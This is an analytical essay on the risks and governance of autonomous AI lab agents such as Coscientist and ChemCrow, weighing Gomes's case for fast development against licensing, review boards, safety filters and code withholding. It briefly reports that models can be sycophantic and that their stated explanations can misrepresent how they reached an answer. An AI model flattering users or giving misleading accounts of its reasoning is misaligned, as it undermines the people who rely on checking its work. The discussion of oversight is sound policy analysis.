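Xiangru Tang, Mark Gerstein and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". For now, they would restrict autonomy to "well-characterized, lower-risk scenarios" that experts have reviewed and tested, and give an agent more freedom as it met safety targets. Their position is close to Gomes's but includes the condition about risk that his remark left out.

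Tang and colleagues differ from Gomes on who may use these systems. They want developers to be certified and users to be licensed after training and an exam, much as drivers are. Committees with expertise in AI safety would assess autonomous research, like the boards that approve clinical studies. They also suggest that a panel of experts could approve each query to a critical tool. Their article proposes these measures but does not test them, and they concede that more thorough checks make a system slower.

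Gomes wants to open experiments to people without specialist training, and he thinks the potential breakthroughs justify the risks, according to The Bradford Era's paraphrase. A licence that took a few days to earn would reduce that benefit only slightly. Requiring a panel to approve every sensitive query would reduce it much more, and would be hard to combine with running 1,000 reactions in a weekend. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* suggests that laboratories, journals and scientific societies decide which tasks to automate. They know the work better than a regulator does, but they also have more to gain from speed.

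New work is hard to separate from routine work because a single project can be both. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with Molecule.one in which an AI system worked on the Chan–Lam coupling, a decades-old reaction that chemists use to join nitrogen to carbon in drug molecules. The system found an unexpected additive that raised yields for more than 80% of the starting materials tested.

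People still had a role, as "near-autonomous" implies. R&D World reports that human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand, on a larger scale, to confirm what the automated laboratory had found in microlitre samples. This was a good check on the results, but it came after the machines had run the reactions, so it did not put a human in the loop and could not have prevented an accident or misuse.

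### "Does it matter?" and "Trust but verify"

Two of Gomes's remarks about checking an AI's work seem to contradict each other. In December 2023 he argued that scientists don't need to understand exactly what decisions Coscientist makes if the output is successful. "If you can't tell the difference, does it matter?" he asked, quoting the television series Westworld, and answered, "I don't think it does." In 2026 he told Scientific American, "Trust but verify," and said that people should use these models as tools, not oracles, and should always be able to check a result before they accept it as true.

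The remarks mostly concern different things, since the 2023 one is about how the system reaches its answer and the 2026 one is about whether the answer is right. A chemist can confirm that a reaction made the intended product without knowing why the AI chose that catalyst, as Boiko did with the coupling reactions. The earlier remark depends on the later one, because somebody has to check the output to know that it was successful. Gomes also valued explanations in 2023, when he praised Coscientist on the podcast for giving a reason for each choice, which the standard statistical method does not do.

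A procedure can yield the correct product and still be unsafe, so someone has to examine the plan for safety before the robot starts. How the system arrived at the plan then matters a good deal. The AI's stated reasons help somewhat, but Tang and colleagues point out that a model's explanations can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

"Trust but verify" is the better rule, but it depends on users being able and willing to verify. Gomes acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2026, when he warned that models can become sycophantic and that this is a problem "if you don't know what you don't know". A biologist who has never run a Suzuki reaction, his example of someone Coscientist could help, is in that position. Experts may not check either. Le Cong, a scientist who develops AI tools for gene editing, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that people are connecting AI to key decision-making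 systems without deeply understanding the risks, and are perhaps too trusting. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises a more distant possibility, that AI systems will produce results too complex for any human to verify. Chemistry has some protection against this because instruments can still identify a substance, but only after someone has made it.

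## Fast development and limited release

Gomes wants safeguards, but he does not want research to wait for them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the only way forward is to "develop these technologies fast", and added, "All I'm saying is let's do it responsibly." His group followed this approach with its first paper, which it published quickly but without the code and prompts that would let anyone copy the system exactly.

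### The argument for speed

Gomes has never set out his case in order. Pieced together from the podcast and from his statement in Carnegie Mellon University's press release, it runs roughly like this:

1. Tools are neither good nor bad, and what matters is the user's intent.
2. The benefits of AI in science "far outweigh the negatives".
3. New AI technology will itself help to reduce the dangers.
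4. Nobody should therefore curtail the research or stifle ideas.
5. Developers still have "a responsibility to acknowledge what could go wrong" and to build fail-safes.

The point about intent is true but settles little. A neutral tool can still greatly increase what a person with bad intentions can do, and its supplier usually can't see those intentions. Accidents, which Gomes also worries about, require no bad intent. He plainly accepts some of this, since he would have had no reason to withhold Coscientist's code if only intent mattered. He probably meant that people should not blame the technology for what criminals do with it.

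His claim about benefits is a judgement without an estimate of either side, but he has given examples. On the podcast he described an unpublished video in which Coscientist wrote working code for a task in about four minutes, while a very good researcher had only faulty code after 15. He told Scientific American about a student who joined in 2024 with no programming background and soon handled the computing side of autonomous research projects. The group also built one of the largest datasets of experimental reactions with kinetics (how fast the reactions go), data that chemists rarely collect because it takes so much work.

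These are real gains, but they are individual cases reported by the system's inventor and are hard to weigh against a rare disaster. Even if Gomes is right about the overall balance, that is a good argument against banning the research but a much weaker one against any particular limit on it. A check that blocks requests for nerve agents, for example, would slow honest chemists somewhat but preserve nearly all of the benefits.

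Gomes said he had "no question" that the technology would help to reduce the dangers. ChemCrow offers some support for this. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox et al., 2024) describes how it automatically compares a requested molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match. But the check exists because the developers added it, not because AI in general advanced quickly, and it doesn't stop people who use a different agent. Developers could work fast on defences and more slowly on autonomy, which is close to what *Risks of AI scientists* recommends.

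### Gain-of-function research and the one bad case

Gomes preferred his comparison with gain-of-function research to a more common one, apparently with Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, though the name is garbled in the transcript. The gain-of-function comparison fits the dual-use test better than it fits Coscientist, because Gomes built Coscientist to make laboratory work easier and the threat was a side effect.

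Gain-of-function research is also a poor precedent for leaving scientists alone. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, then required extra review before it would fund the riskiest proposals. Gomes may have been thinking of such rules, since he then said there are frameworks to draw on. If so, his comparison supports reviewing dangerous work before it starts, which would make development slower than he suggests elsewhere.

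Gomes's fear that one bad case could make society reject the benefits links his support for fast development with his support for limited release. If a single crime could turn the public against AI in science, the people who most want progress should also most want safeguards. He gave no example of such a backlash, but it is plausible. The same fear could tempt developers to keep quiet about near misses, though Gomes's group published the results of its dual-use test.

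### What the group has released

In the April 2023 preprint, Boiko and colleagues withheld their data, code and prompts because of safety concerns, but promised to release them in "later versions of this work". In the later Nature version, they wrote instead that all three would be "only fully released after the development of US regulations" on AI and its uses in science.

The group put a simpler implementation of the system on the code-sharing website GitHub, along with the generated outputs from its quantitative analysis. It warned that this version might not produce the same results, but said that it would help readers understand the approach. Nature's reviewers could try the real system through a web application.

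On the podcast, Nathan Labenz asked what would make Gomes comfortable with a full release. "I do not know how to answer your question," Gomes said, at least not in a way that would satisfy him at that point. He did not want such systems available without guardrails like those his group had added. After mentioning the GitHub version, he said that many of the things that worried him most were not available anywhere. He may have been referring partly to unreleased pieces of his own system.

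In less than a year, the promise had become conditional and then an open question. Gomes's podcast answer is less tidy than the statement in Nature but probably closer to what he thought. It is unclear whether the group has added anything to the repository since.

### Whether US rules have met the condition

The condition does not specify a law, an agency or what the regulations should require. According to Boiko and colleagues, Nature accepted the paper on 27 October 2023. That was three days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, so the authors may have written the condition without any particular rule in mind.

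Stoughton reports that Gomes was one of several researchers who advised the government on efforts such as that order. Gomes called the order "a very good path forward" on the podcast, but he could not say what would justify a full release, so he evidently did not think the order was enough. It mainly instructed federal agencies to act, and any detailed regulations would have had to come later. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

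Some states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law covers how a university group should release a chemistry agent. If "US regulations" means federal rules for AI in science, the condition does not seem to have been met, though someone reading it more loosely could count the state laws.

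A better condition would concern the code itself, since the existence of a regulation does not change how safe Coscientist is. The group could commit to releasing the code once independent testers had tried and failed to get harmful help from the system, or once equally capable tools were public. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* suggests controlling dual-use risks through safety assessments at publication or indirect regulation by the scientific community, neither of which would have to wait for the US government.

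### Does withholding the code help?

The Nature paper itself contains the best argument against its precaution. Right after stating the condition, Boiko and colleagues write that others can reproduce the outcomes using agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for connecting an LLM to tools.

Gomes said on The Cognitive Revolution that Daniil Boiko took less than a day to build the version that convinced him the idea would work. The group had no mature frameworks then, so it wrote its own software, which Gomes called "incredibly vanilla in some ways". He advised engineers that they do not need complicated tools to do interesting work. Three people built the system from scratch in four weeks, so a competent programmer with its published design and better tools could presumably build something similar faster.

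Programmers have already done this with another closed system, Google's AI Co-Scientist. Their open adaptation, *Open Coscientist*, is based on Google's research paper and generates and ranks hypotheses. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Gomes's agent. The project shows that outsiders can build an imitation from a published description, though it doesn't prove that the imitation works as well as the original.

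Withholding the code still had some value in 2023. Gomes said the prompts strongly affected how well the system used its tools and retrieved information, and that his group had tested many variations. A copy made without those prompts might have worked worse. People who could not program would have gained the most from a finished system and were the least able to rebuild it. So the precaution probably delayed unskilled users somewhat and skilled ones very little.

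As of late 2026, most of that value is gone, because general-purpose models can now search the web, write code and operate other software without Coscientist's help. Publishing the 2023 code today would probably add little to what a criminal can already get, but publishing any stronger tools the group has built since might add more.

Bran and colleagues chose differently with ChemCrow. They published records of all their experiments and argued that "extensive mitigation strategies are not currently essential", because the agent's risks were similar to those of its open-source tools used separately. They would reconsider if new tools brought notable new risks. They were right to compare the agent with what people could already get. But they also say that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts, which a collection of separate specialist tools does not do, so some of the added risk comes from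 combining the tools.

### What it costs other scientists

Carnegie Mellon called Coscientist's work "fully traceable and reproducible" in a press release because the system documents each step. That may be true for someone who has the system, but other scientists have only the simpler version, the published examples and the judgment of Nature's reviewers. They cannot, for instance, rerun the dual-use test on the same agent with more prompts.

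A full release would only partly solve this. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that individual results are hard to reproduce with closed models such as GPT-4, because researchers have limited control over them. But other groups could at least run the original prompts on newer models to see which findings depended on GPT-4.

Withholding the code is also hard to reconcile with Gomes's wish to open science to more people. On the podcast, he said he thought people who can't get to a laboratory because they have to care for a child or a parent could still do science. In the preprint, he and his students hoped that small groups and even individuals could run complex experiments. Such groups and individuals lose the most when code is unavailable, because a rich laboratory can pay a programmer to rebuild it.

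Gomes wants access to be very wide. "You don't have to have robots or automation systems," he said at a presentation that The Bradford Era covered. Coscientist can also advise a scientist working by hand. That would help a poorly equipped college, but no cloud lab would be checking the experiment.

Selling access, as Gomes and Boiko planned to do, is one way to reconcile these aims. A company can keep records, close suspicious accounts and improve its guardrails, whereas anyone who downloads the full code can delete them. Whether this opens up science depends on the price. The company would also have both safety and commercial reasons to keep the code private, and an outsider can't easily tell which matter more. The timing suggests caution, because the group first withheld the code in April 2023, when it declared no competing interests.

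### Spotte-Smith's objection

Spotte-Smith (2025), from Gomes's own department, raises a more basic challenge. *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences* examines whether chemists can use general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and still follow their professional codes of ethics. It compares four codes, including the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which support the international ban on chemical weapons. The codes broadly agree that chemists should protect people and the environment, share ideas openly, speak truthfully, and avoid misusing technology or developing it for destructive ends.

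Spotte-Smith first concluded that general-purpose models are "essentially incompatible with the moral practice of chemistry", but by June 2025 had softened this to "in many ways incompatible" with ethical practice. In both versions, Spotte-Smith saw fewer problems with models built specifically for chemistry. Besides misuse, the objections cover environmental damage, labour, prejudice in the models' output and the reliability of knowledge, so better guardrails would not answer most of them.

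Spotte-Smith rejects arguments from "net good" for two reasons, and this is the part that bears most directly on Gomes. First, chemists often can't measure the good and harm their work will do, and research meant to be beneficial may later serve a bad purpose. Second, the benefits of chemistry tend to be spread thinly over many people, while its harms fall heavily on a few, such as communities near chemical plants, so work that does net good can still cause severe suffering.

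Both reasons count against the claim that the benefits "far outweigh the negatives". Gomes has not measured either side, and faster drug discovery elsewhere would be little comfort to the victims of a poisoning. But it is difficult to avoid weighing benefits against harms. Almost any new method in chemistry could help someone make something harmful, and a rule that ignored the benefits would forbid a great deal of ordinary research. The codes' aims can also conflict in a case like Coscientist, where publishing the software would serve openness but withholding it would serve security. A chemist then has to judge how much good or harm each choice would do.

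When Gomes spoke to Scientific American for its March 2026 issue, he again called himself "incredibly optimistic" about the benefits and did not mention Spotte-Smith's critique. His earlier statements partly answer it, because he treats fail-safes as a duty and not just as a way to improve the balance of benefits and risks. But they do not explain why the people most exposed to the risks should accept his estimate of the benefits.
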